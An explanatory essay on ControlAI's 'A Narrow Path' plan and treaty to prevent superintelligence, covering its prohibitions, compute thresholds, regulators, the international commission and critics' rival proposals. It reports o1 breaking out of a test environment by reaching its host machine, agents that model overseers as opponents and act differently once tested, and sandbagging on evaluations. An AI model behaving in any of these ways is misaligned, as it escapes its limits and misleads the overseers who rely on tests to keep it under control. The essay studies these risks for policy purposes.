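# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan for a treaty to prevent superintelligence

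## The plan's argument and the measures it asks of each country

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan for preventing the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses human intelligence across general tasks. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, published it on 2 October 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the plan's authors as Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, was the lead author, as Wood noted in *The Narrow Path* (2024). The group began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Its central demand has not changed since the plan came out, and Miotti repeated it in June 2026 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

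*A Narrow Path* is written for policymakers and divides its plan into three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should set up at once, strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for the next twenty years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undoing Phase 0. Phase 2, Flourishing, is for developing the science to measure intelligence and then building "transformative" AI, which would be very powerful but would stay under human control. Each phase creates the conditions for the next, because nobody can do decades of patient science during a race, and the stop will not last for decades if countries suspect one another of cheating. ControlAI kept this order in its later campaign strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, in which individual countries legislate first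 and a treaty follows.

### The case for a twenty-year stop

*A Narrow Path* explicitly assumes that AI poses a risk of extinction and considers what response would solve the problem for at least twenty years. Miotti set out the reasons for believing in that risk more fully in a long interview in October 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

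Part of the plan's argument is that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. They know that a model trained with more computing power will generally be more capable, and they have fitted curves, called scaling laws, to this pattern. But the curves only summarise past observations. A developer can forecast that ten times the computing power will give a better model, but not whether that model will program as well as a professional, or at what size a model becomes good at persuading people. Miotti compares the situation with the study of heat before thermometers, when people could tell hot water from cold but had no scale. Without a scale for intelligence, regulators cannot find the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable, subtract a safety margin as engineers do, and let everyone build up to that limit.

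The argument also concerns control. The main method at the time for making chat models well behaved was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Miotti objects that this shapes behaviour from the outside and gives developers little information about what the system has learned internally or how it will act in settings unlike its training. Miotti thinks even the companies do not expect the method to work on superintelligence. Even if one company found a method that did work, its competitors, some of them in other countries, could still release systems without it. The plan therefore consists mostly of law, with research coming later.

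Miotti believes that extinction is the default outcome. That is a large step from "nobody knows how to control it", and the interview contains no worked-out argument for it. Miotti relies on warnings from others, among them new Nobel laureates, the heads of the AI companies and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, and grants that some people are sceptical. Sceptical readers may still accept the more modest claim that developers cannot say in advance what their next model will be able to do, and most of the detailed rules in Phase 0 depend only on that claim.

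A Narrow Path predicted superintelligence within three to fifteen years. Miotti says the three-year figure comes from a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The fifteen-year figure assumes that scaling slows and better algorithms supply the remaining progress. The exact date matters little to the argument, because even five to ten years is a tight deadline for governments.

The plan's figure of twenty years is a guess at how long it takes to build institutions and found a science, with extra time added because large projects overrun. Miotti calls the number a "forcing function" because it makes the planners ask whether the whole package would really hold for that long, whereas a vaguer aim would let them settle for measures that help a little. This is a sensible way to plan, but if the science took thirty years, the same argument would justify thirty. Miotti agreed when the interviewer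 suggested that superintelligence should wait for as long as the problems take to solve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that also wants a halt, was sceptical of a fixed term for the moratorium in MIRI's *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

Other AI development would continue during the stop. Miotti expects that, at current rates, AI short of superintelligence would change schools and offices within five to ten years and automate most labour within the twenty years of the stop. ControlAI spoke favourably of narrow or "tool" AI for cancer research, economic growth and national security in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government.

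### Four prohibitions

The simplest measure in Phase 0 is a ban on superintelligence. It would stop companies from openly setting out to build such a system, as several now do. ControlAI's later policy brief for national legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, restates the ban as a rule that no AI system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks. The wording would matter a good deal in court because, read literally, it sets a lower threshold than "greatly surpasses". The 2025 submission went lower still, warning against AI that merely matches people at every economically valuable task.

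Such a ban is also hard to enforce on its own. A Narrow Path itself says that nobody can measure the quantity the ban limits, so a regulator might not learn of a breach until the forbidden system exists. The remaining prohibitions cover things an inspector could look for sooner.

One measure forbids AIs that improve AIs. It is meant to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system helps to build a better one, which builds a better one still, faster than people can follow. Miotti treats this ban as necessary for all the other measures, because a system that can improve itself can outgrow any limit a regulator has set.

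Taken broadly, the rule would outlaw a lot of ordinary programming, so *A Narrow Path* narrows it by coining the term "found system" for an AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. The programmers of a large language model, for example, don't write its instructions as they would for ordinary software. They write only a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers step by step to reduce the model's errors, and they cannot read the resulting model as they would read their own code. The ban applies when one found system improves another. People may still improve AI, and handwritten code may optimise other handwritten code.

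In the interview, Miotti said that GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5 would be a clear violation, while using an AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development would clearly be allowed. The plan also does not cover the use of AI in chip design, which looks like a gap, though faster chips would still count towards the limits on computing power described below. A harder case is an engineer at an AI company who asks a language model for code and then uses that code to improve the company's next model. Miotti considers this more dangerous the more of the work people delegate to the AI, and would leave borderline cases to company protocols and the courts. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that their engineers worked this way, and the practice has since become much more common.

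The plan's own summary on the internet forum LessWrong argues that the definition confines the ban to a very small subset of AI activity. A reader asked whether the definition covered ChatGPT and nearly every other useful system. It does, since these are all found systems, but the ban restricts only their use in improving or developing other AI systems. Someone who drafts letters with ChatGPT would notice no change. The burden is heavy, but it falls almost entirely on the companies that build AI. ControlAI's brief is less precise than the plan. It says AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, "particularly" those that people did not write directly, which leaves it unclear how far the rule applies to handwritten systems.

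The third prohibition concerns AIs that can break out of their environment, meaning the computer system to which their developers have confined them. An AI that can copy itself elsewhere can get around every other safeguard, such as a limit on what it may do inside a data centre. Miotti's example came from OpenAI's tests of its model o1, reported in September 2024. The testers had given o1 a computer security puzzle that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the machine hosting the puzzle, started a fresh copy of the environment and finished the task there. People disagree about whether this counts as breaking out, because the model crossed one boundary but never left the server. Miotti concludes from this disagreement that outside inspectors, not the company, should decide such cases.

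The interviewer objected that no company wants its systems to escape, so a law might be unnecessary. Miotti answered that companies also have an incentive to give their systems more access. An AI agent with unrestricted access to a firm's computers is more useful in the short run than an isolated one, and competitors will be tempted to grant that access. Under the plan, a developer must show that it is not deliberately building systems that can escape. If it discovers that ability by accident, it must remove or contain it, or give up the system. The brief would also let a regulator forbid access to outside systems and networks, even where someone has authorised it, if the regulator judges the extent of the access unsafe by design. That could apply to many commercial agents, which are marketed on their ability to use customers' email and software.

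The last ban is on *unbounded AIs*, ControlAI's name for systems for which no one can give a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not do specified dangerous things. This ban addresses the accidental route to superintelligence, in which a company trains a large model without knowing what it will be able to do, and it turns out far more capable than anyone intended. Engineers in other fields work out what a design will do before they build it. A bridge designer, for example, calculates how many cars the bridge will carry before construction begins.

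The requirement is easy to meet for narrow systems. A developer whose network was trained only on medical images, and can only report whether they show cancer, can be confident that it will not break into a bank. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is similar. It is very capable, but it outputs only protein structures. Miotti suggests that the developer of a general-purpose model might show, for example, that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not learned the subject indirectly. Miotti thinks that bounding a general system is possible in principle but says that nobody has done it.

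This admission makes the ban on unbounded AIs potentially the most drastic of the four. If no one can yet bound a general-purpose model, a strict regulator would have to refuse all of them, including those that people already use every day. The ban's effect in practice depends on what evidence the regulator accepts, and the evidence available in early 2025 was thin. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as saying that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report that Miotti and Akash Wasil, in an earlier paper, said developers should ideally prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but conceded that this is not possible in practice and settled for broader assessments of risk. Some general models would pass a standard of that sort, but it would bring back much of the guesswork that the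 ban was meant to end.

### Licences and thresholds

Developers could also reach superintelligence gradually, without breaking any prohibition, by making each model somewhat larger than the last. The plan addresses this through licensing. ControlAI's brief contains three licences, with figures based on the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how powerful a data centre is.

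| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | Present a detailed plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track their hardware and check the identity of their customers |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Show that their changes keep the model within the safety rules; approval is automatic if its capabilities do not rise significantly |

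The risk plans must match the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the training licence would in part make those promises legally binding. The brief sets its training threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues record that the EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An earlier treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil set a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the brief's.

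Together, the two thresholds make an unlicensed data centre a very poor place to train a large model in secret. A data centre that runs at exactly 10^17 FLOP/s, and so just escapes the compute licence, would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to accumulate 10^25 FLOP, even with every chip working at full speed without a pause. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it would need nearly eight years. A data centre a hundred times as powerful could do the same work in under twelve days at full speed, but it would need a licence, and its operator would have to know who the customer was.

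Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the plan also limits the total computing power of any single data centre. He explained the limit using "breakout time", a nuclear arms control term for the time a state would need to produce a bomb once it had decided to break the rules. If no data centre is large enough to train a forbidden model quickly, a violator must first smuggle in more chips and then wait, and inspectors can work out in advance roughly how much time they would have to detect the violation.

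Now take a developer near the training threshold. The usual estimate of the computing power that a language model needs is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to

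6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 10 per cent short of the threshold. The developer needs no training licence. With 17 trillion tokens it would need one, although the two models would be almost indistinguishable in use. Any numerical limit has this defect, and a developer could well choose the size of a model with the limit in mind.

A developer whose training run falls below the threshold would still face regulation. To finish the smaller run in ninety days, it would have to rent computers working at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, over eleven times the level at which a data centre needs a compute licence. ControlAI's brief also applies the four prohibitions to models of every size.

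The largest training runs of 2026 almost certainly use far more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers seldom publish the totals, but the 2023 US executive order and California's vetoed 2024 bill SB 1047 already targeted runs above 10^26, ten times the brief's threshold. A training licence on the brief's terms would apply to every leading developer.

A harder problem is that computing power is only a proxy for ability. Miotti concedes this and gives two examples. Researchers learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of its training data, and got much better results from the same number of operations. OpenAI's o1 improved its answers by computing for longer after the user had asked a question, which a count of training operations does not include. For such cases the plan has a second trigger. Evaluators would give AI systems the same tasks as people who work remotely, and a system that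 outperformed those people would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little computing power had gone into it. Nobody had built an official test of this kind when Miotti described it, and Miotti expected the first attempts to be imperfect. But such a test would repair the weakest point of the licensing scheme, because it would measure ability directly.

### The national regulator

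In its brief, ControlAI proposes that AI safety institutes issue the licences and enforce the bans. Britain, the United States and other countries had set up these institutes to study advanced models, and ControlAI would turn them into independent regulators with legal powers. An AI Safety Board at the head of each would set the thresholds, decide which capabilities require a licence, and order the shutdown of models or applications. A scientific advisory group would keep the board informed as the technology changed. The board would have a great deal of discretion by design, because a threshold fixed in statute would go out of date with each improvement in algorithms.

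A developer that broke a prohibition could lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted and face criminal prosecution. The plan itself goes further, giving regulators independent of political decision-making the power to stop a training run or an entire project, have the responsible team dismissed, and in extreme cases dissolve the company and auction its assets. Few regulators in any industry have such powers over firms this large. The powers would still apply only within each country, so a developer refused a licence in one could apply in another, or move to one that requires none.

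## The treaty and the international institutions

No single country's law would cover every developer. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* points out that even if the United States stopped every American company from building superintelligence anywhere in the world, a Chinese company could still build it, and Alibaba openly intends to. If that system escaped human control, Americans would be in as much danger as everyone else.

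It is also hard for one country to keep restricting AI alone. Miotti described to the Future of Life Institute how a government that limits its own AI industry watches other countries rush ahead and begins to ask why it should accept the disadvantage. Each extra country or company with a dangerous technology also adds another chance of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that every developer has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Over twenty years, the risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent, with one developer and 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent, with ten. Phase 1 therefore starts from non-proliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous systems in as few hands as possible. For sufficiently powerful models, this would rule out releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

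*A Narrow Path* calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed". Miotti argues that if one powerful country tried to force a ban on the rest, the result could be nuclear war, because some of those countries have nuclear weapons. This risk gives governments a strong reason to negotiate. Since it doesn't give them a reason to trust one another afterwards, much of Phase 1 is about checking compliance.

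The interviewer raised the objection that a body able to stop anyone on Earth from building something would have more power than many people could accept. Miotti replied that the world already forbids private nuclear and biological weapons, and that acting early is less intrusive. Inspectors can watch a few buildings while dangerous training still needs enormous data centres, but they would have to monitor people's homes if the same technology reached every home.

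### The draft treaty of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), published eleven months before the plan, sets out a draft agreement in thirteen articles. The draft has two compute thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers must follow safety rules such as outside audits, information security and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, by their armed forces as well as by companies. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing power they need.

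These limits are severe. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, which falls just short of needing a training licence under ControlAI's brief, is nine times the draft's ceiling. Because the draft also bans possession and use, it would probably have required states to switch off the best chatbots of 2023. The rival treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has the same ceiling of 10^24.

Under the draft, states report the amount and location of their advanced hardware and accept checks on the sites that hold it. They rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run before it crosses the upper threshold or immediately afterwards. States report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, and their leaders share a hotline.

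The draft treaty does little to enforce these duties. States promise only to negotiate in good faith over an international agency and over access for independent evaluators. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, so no court can compel them. A state may leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. This wording is close to that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The draft would come into force sixty days after a second state ratified it, whether the two states were the United States and China or countries with no AI industry.

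The plan keeps the idea of limiting computing power but gives it much less weight. The four prohibitions described above apply to all members, each member must have its own licensing system, and the plan limits the size of data centres as well as training runs. The International AI Safety Commission polices the treaty, and GUARD researches very powerful AI. Miotti and Wasil would have given both jobs to one body, which would then have had to inspect itself.

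### The International AI Safety Commission

Miotti modelled the Commission on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Scholefield and colleagues recount that a UN conference approved the agency's statute in 1956 and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 widened its mandate. The Commission would monitor the world's stock of AI computing power, check that members are licensing developers and enforcing the prohibitions, and help members monitor one another. National regulators would still deal with AI companies.

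The comparison works because AI, like a nuclear bomb, depends on scarce physical resources. Large data centres are expensive, conspicuous and use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make their chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. Miotti admits that the comparison fails in one respect, because an AI agent, unlike a warhead, acts on its own and may model its overseers as an opponent would. An inspector who tests such an agent cannot assume that it will behave the same way after the test.

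Checks on compliance could begin with old methods, such as visits by inspectors and records of electricity use. Miotti estimated that the cap on each data centre would then lengthen the breakout time to years. He called the cap high but gave the interviewer no figure.

A violator might instead spread one training run over many sites, such as a hundred data centres each working at 10^17 FLOP/s, the level at which ControlAI's brief begins to require a compute licence. If they worked as smoothly as a single machine, together they could perform 10^25 operations in 10^6 seconds, or under twelve days. In practice the run would take longer, because the chips must constantly exchange results and links between distant sites are slow. If the delays cut the speed by nine tenths, it would take nearly four months. Miotti accepts that this is a real way to cheat and relies on monitoring and sanctions to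 deter it. The data-centre cap would therefore delay a violator by years only if inspectors also watch the smaller sites and the traffic between them.

In the longer run, Miotti hopes for chips that can do part of the checking. Such a chip could check whether a training run is authorised, whether the operator's licence is still valid, and how much computing power the run has used. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, was among those working on designs in 2024. Miotti thinks these chips would give inspectors a far better view than nuclear inspectors have, but does not want governments to wait for them. Chips that companies had already bought would lack these functions, so inspectors would have to count those by other means.

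Members would sanction countries that broke the rules, and would use both sanctions and rewards on countries outside the system. Miotti did not specify the scale of the sanctions in the interview. The obvious sanction is to stop selling chips to the offender, which would badly hurt a country that imports them but do much less harm to one with its own chip industry.

When pressed on whether international law is strong enough to support the plan, Miotti pointed to the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had some violators, and the widespread bans on human cloning. These precedents are uneven, since the weapons convention has no inspectorate and the US Congress never passed a ban on cloning. The IAEA is the closest model for the Commission, but unlike AI, the nuclear material it monitors does not become more potent every year.

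### GUARD and the rewards for joining

The interviewer asked why a country such as Nigeria should sign the treaty if powerful AI might make its economy grow faster outside it. Miotti replied that Nigeria shares the risk of extinction and would also benefit from the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory often described as a "CERN for AI" after the European centre for particle physics. With the kind of security that states use for military secrets, GUARD could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do. Countries that had signed the treaty would receive its results once GUARD had shown them to be safe.

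Miotti and Tolga Bilge, two of the plan's authors, had each proposed a similar laboratory before. Scholefield and colleagues describe Miotti's Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would develop the models that needed more than 10^24 FLOP. They also describe Bilge's treaty, which would create a joint laboratory for models above 10^23 FLOP and ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, including the laboratory's own. The laboratory could therefore use up to 250 times as much computation for a model as anyone else.

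GUARD would also have to stop short of superintelligence. Its task is to build "transformative" AI that people can control, and so give countries a way to pursue ambitions that might otherwise turn into a race. The exemption is still the riskiest part of Phase 1. If developers cannot predict what a large model will be able to do, neither can GUARD's scientists, at least until Phase 2 succeeds. Tight security helps much less against a model with unexpected abilities than against theft. A fixed ceiling like Bilge's would limit the danger, but it would also limit what GUARD could offer its members.

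The interviewer noticed another weakness in the offer, which is that much of what GUARD discovered could be used for harm as well as good. An AI that designed medicines as well as AlphaFold predicts proteins might also design pathogens. Miotti would therefore release only research that was safe by design, and would send some of the rest to member governments alone. Nigeria would give up a freedom now in exchange for a share of whatever GUARD later judged safe to hand over. That is a fair bargain if members trust the people making the judgement, so control of GUARD would matter to small countries at least as much as its budget. One reader of the plan's summary on LessWrong suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to raise money and win over the industry. This might make GUARD more productive, but it would bring back some of the commercial pressure that a joint laboratory is supposed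 to remove.

### Why the cap must fall

A compute cap that stays at the same number becomes looser every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations. Assume that training methods become twice as efficient each year. After five years, 10^25 FLOP buys what 2^5 × 10^25 = 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP bought at the start. To hold the permitted level of capability steady, the cap has to halve every year:

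| Years since the start | What 10^25 FLOP buys, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Cap that holds capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 9.8 × 10^21 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^31 | 9.5 × 10^18 |

The real rate may be higher. Ho and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the cap after five years would be about 5.5 × 10^22. Their uncertainty range of five to fourteen months gives a five-year cap between 2.4 × 10^21 and 5 × 10^23, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since 2023. No treaty could sensibly set such a schedule in advance, so someone must have the power to change the cap.

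Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft provides for this. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, and the future agency would adjust both thresholds. Yearly meetings may be too infrequent. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, two researchers on AI regulation, as recommending a review every couple of months. The draft also bans possession, so each time the cap was lowered, some older models would become illegal even though they were no more capable than new models it still allowed. A workable rule would have to hold each model to the cap in force when its developer trained it.

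Each country's AI Safety Board could lower its own thresholds. The remote-worker test is a backstop, but it works only on systems that already exist, whereas a lower cap prevents the training run.

The last row of the table is the most troubling for a twenty-year stop. A good graphics card for video games performs roughly 10^14 operations per second, so it could reach 9.5 × 10^18 in about twenty-six hours. If efficiency doubled every year for twenty years, inspectors would need to watch home computers, which is the surveillance that Miotti hopes early action will avoid. Progress might well slow under the treaty, since researchers would lose their largest experiments and the help of AI systems, but no one knows by how much. The 2023 draft defines "algorithmic improvement" in its first article but does not restrict it. Another reader on LessWrong thought the main weakness of *A Narrow Path*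 was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop such improvement.

### Phase 2

Phase 2 begins with an attempt to build a direct measure of intelligence, which would make these adjustments to a proxy unnecessary. Miotti complains that machine learning has relied for years on brittle tests. Researchers write an exam, developers train their models until they pass it, and someone writes a harder one. The scores compare models with one another, but governments need to know how models compare with people. Miotti would start from comparisons like the remote-worker test. If a model could do 80 or 90 per cent of a salesperson's work, researchers would record where it failed. They would then use many such measurements to develop a theory that predicts what a new design will do.

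The interviewer doubted that theory usually comes before building in science. Engineers built steam engines, watched them fail and improved them well before anyone had a full theory of heat. Miotti answered that a factory explosion kills some people and the survivors can learn from it, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave no survivors. The builders of the first atomic bomb could at least use nuclear physics to calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Even with that theory, the designers of the 1954 American Castle Bravo test expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. Miotti's reply is strongest for systems that could cause irreversible harm. For weaker systems, Miotti also wants plenty of experiments and expects the theory to grow out of them.

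AI that is safe by design is the other half of Phase 2. Developers would write a precise specification of what a system may and may not do, then prove mathematically that the system meets it. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, at great expense. Miotti would begin with partial proofs, such as a proof that a system with a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access cannot do certain kinds of damage. In 2024 Miotti pointed to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, as a sign that narrow AI could make such work cheaper, and machine proof has improved a great deal since then. Writing the specification is still the hard part, because nobody can define what it means for a general-purpose AI not to harm people as exactly as a programmer can define what it means for a helicopter's software not to crash.

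The 2023 draft allows the agency to lift the moratorium on "compelling evidence" that the agency can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* has the more modest goal of transformative AI that remains a tool. With a working science of intelligence, regulators could replace the compute cap with a limit on measured capability. Non-proliferation would continue even then, because a perfectly obedient system can still help its owner make a weapon. Miotti also expects whoever controls such systems to gain great economic and military power, and sees GUARD as the countries' commitment to share the benefits.

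## Where critics and rival plans disagree

Few people have formally reviewed *A Narrow Path*. The earliest criticism came from LessWrong readers in October 2024. One reader checked the claims in the plan's introduction against their sources and thought the sources supported about half of them. For example, the introduction claimed that AI can rival humanity and cited a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article did not support it.

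In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short research competitions, asked entrants to find weaknesses in the plan. ControlAI co-hosted the exercise, so it was not an independent review. Gideon Daniel Giftson, whose entry is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, examined all six policies and found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, inequities in the licensing system and no preparation for rare, extreme events. Giftson proposed stricter controls than the plan does, with oversight starting in chip factories and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them are good enough. Giftson thought even these measures would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence.

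The closest thing to a professional assessment is *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of MIRI. It lists the measures that five plans would need and grades how ready each measure is. It includes *A Narrow Path* partly because few plans for a halt are detailed enough to assess. Inspections of data centres and records of chip shipments need no new technology, but chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use are at the lowest grade of readiness. Most of the five plans rely on some measures at that grade.

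David Wood, who chaired a public discussion with Miotti in November 2024, endorsed the plan with reservations. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), he called the Phase 0 measures as good a starting point as any, but wanted the agreement to allow for a change of course. Countries would pause all new AI if the science of intelligence went badly, and could let a single international body build superintelligence if it went well.

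Nearly all of these reviewers were already worried about superintelligence, and they tested the plan's remedies much harder than its premise.

### Can a ban on AIs improving AIs be narrow?

One LessWrong commenter doubted that this ban belonged in the plan, because it guarded against few dangers that the other three prohibitions missed. The commenter also thought that any version strict enough to help would be too unpopular to pass. ControlAI replied by citing its definition of found systems, which another reader noted includes ChatGPT. The ban restricts only the use of such systems to develop other AI, so how narrow it is in practice depends on how much of that work AI already does.

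By late 2026 the answer at OpenAI was a great deal. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
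| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they don't show what share of all its research the agents do. OpenAI also says that people remain central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). But some of its researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on agents, and they would be unlikely to spend that much on trivial help.

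If considerable help from one model in developing the next is a violation, as Miotti thinks, the ban would stop much of what these agents do. The results for particular kinds of work show where the arguments would start. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. An agent that only raises an alarm when a run goes wrong is similar to Miotti's example of permitted help, transcribing a meeting, whereas an agent that changes the settings and restarts the run is improving another AI. Agents succeeded at 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for customers. Such code can make a model cheaper to run, which allows it to spend longer on each question, even though the code does not make the model cleverer.

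The ban would therefore burden the companies far more than it would have in 2024, which strengthens one of the commenter's complaints. The other, that the ban adds little, is now much harder to defend, because the ban can stop companies from doing AI research with agents they have already trained, which rules about training cannot do.

Some researchers have looked for a milder rule. In 2024 a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without human approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes up that proposal, but what counts as approval is unclear. An engineer who signed off hundreds of changes a day without reading them would technically comply, but this would not slow development. A participant in another online discussion asked whether regulators would need to measure how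 autonomous a company's research had become and set a limit on it. Barnett and colleagues list a simpler partial measure, in which developers' rules for their models' behaviour would include refusing to speed up AI research. They see no technical obstacle to it, though it would do little about models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

An experiment could settle part of this dispute. A company could give agents to some of its research teams but not others for several months, then compare how much each group improved its models. A small difference would support the commenter. If the difference were large, the ban would be justified despite its drawbacks, and regulators could also learn from the results which uses mattered most and leave the others unrestricted.

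### Do compute limits track danger?

Both sides accept that computing power is only a proxy for danger. Defenders of this measure value it because inspectors can count chips. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who describe a threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that need closer study.

But some capable models could be trained without a licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the best of its time, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither would need a training licence under ControlAI's brief. An entrant in the Apart exercise who studied how the plan would work in China made the same point about two other Chinese models, DeepSeek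 V3 and Kimi K2. The entrant also raised the problem of models that, like o1, gain much of their ability from computation after training.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, respond with much lower limits:

| Size of a new training run | ControlAI's brief | Agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No training licence | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | No training licence | Approval and monitoring |
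| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | No training licence | Prohibited |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Licence required | Prohibited |

They chose a low ceiling on the scale of training because nobody knows what scale would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models, which Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft would not have allowed.

They are also strict about hardware, and would require anyone who owned more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so together they perform 1.6 × 10^16, about a sixth of the level at which ControlAI's brief requires a compute licence. Even at full speed, sixteen chips would take about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations. They could reach the lower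 threshold of 10^22 in about a week, so that threshold would be much harder to police.

The larger difference between the two plans is that the MIRI agreement also restricts research. ControlAI would let people go on improving algorithms, and regulators would lower the compute cap to keep up. Scher and colleagues think this cannot work for long. They estimate that the cap would have to fall by a factor of three each year, until it covered home computers. Regulators could plan for a steady decline, but they would have little warning of a sudden advance like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer cut the computing power required by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A new approach that needed far fewer chips could make the whole system ineffective.

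Their agreement would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check whether medium-sized training runs used any method not on an approved list, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

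Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting state supervision of scientists to guard against a danger they consider remote.

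ControlAI can reply that its four prohibitions apply to models of every size, so a small but dangerous model would still be illegal. But it is hard to find out that such a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that slightly rewording a test can change a model's score considerably. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is easier than helping a novice do real harm. A reviewer of Giftson's entry praised it for raising "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. If sandbagging is common, failing a test is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

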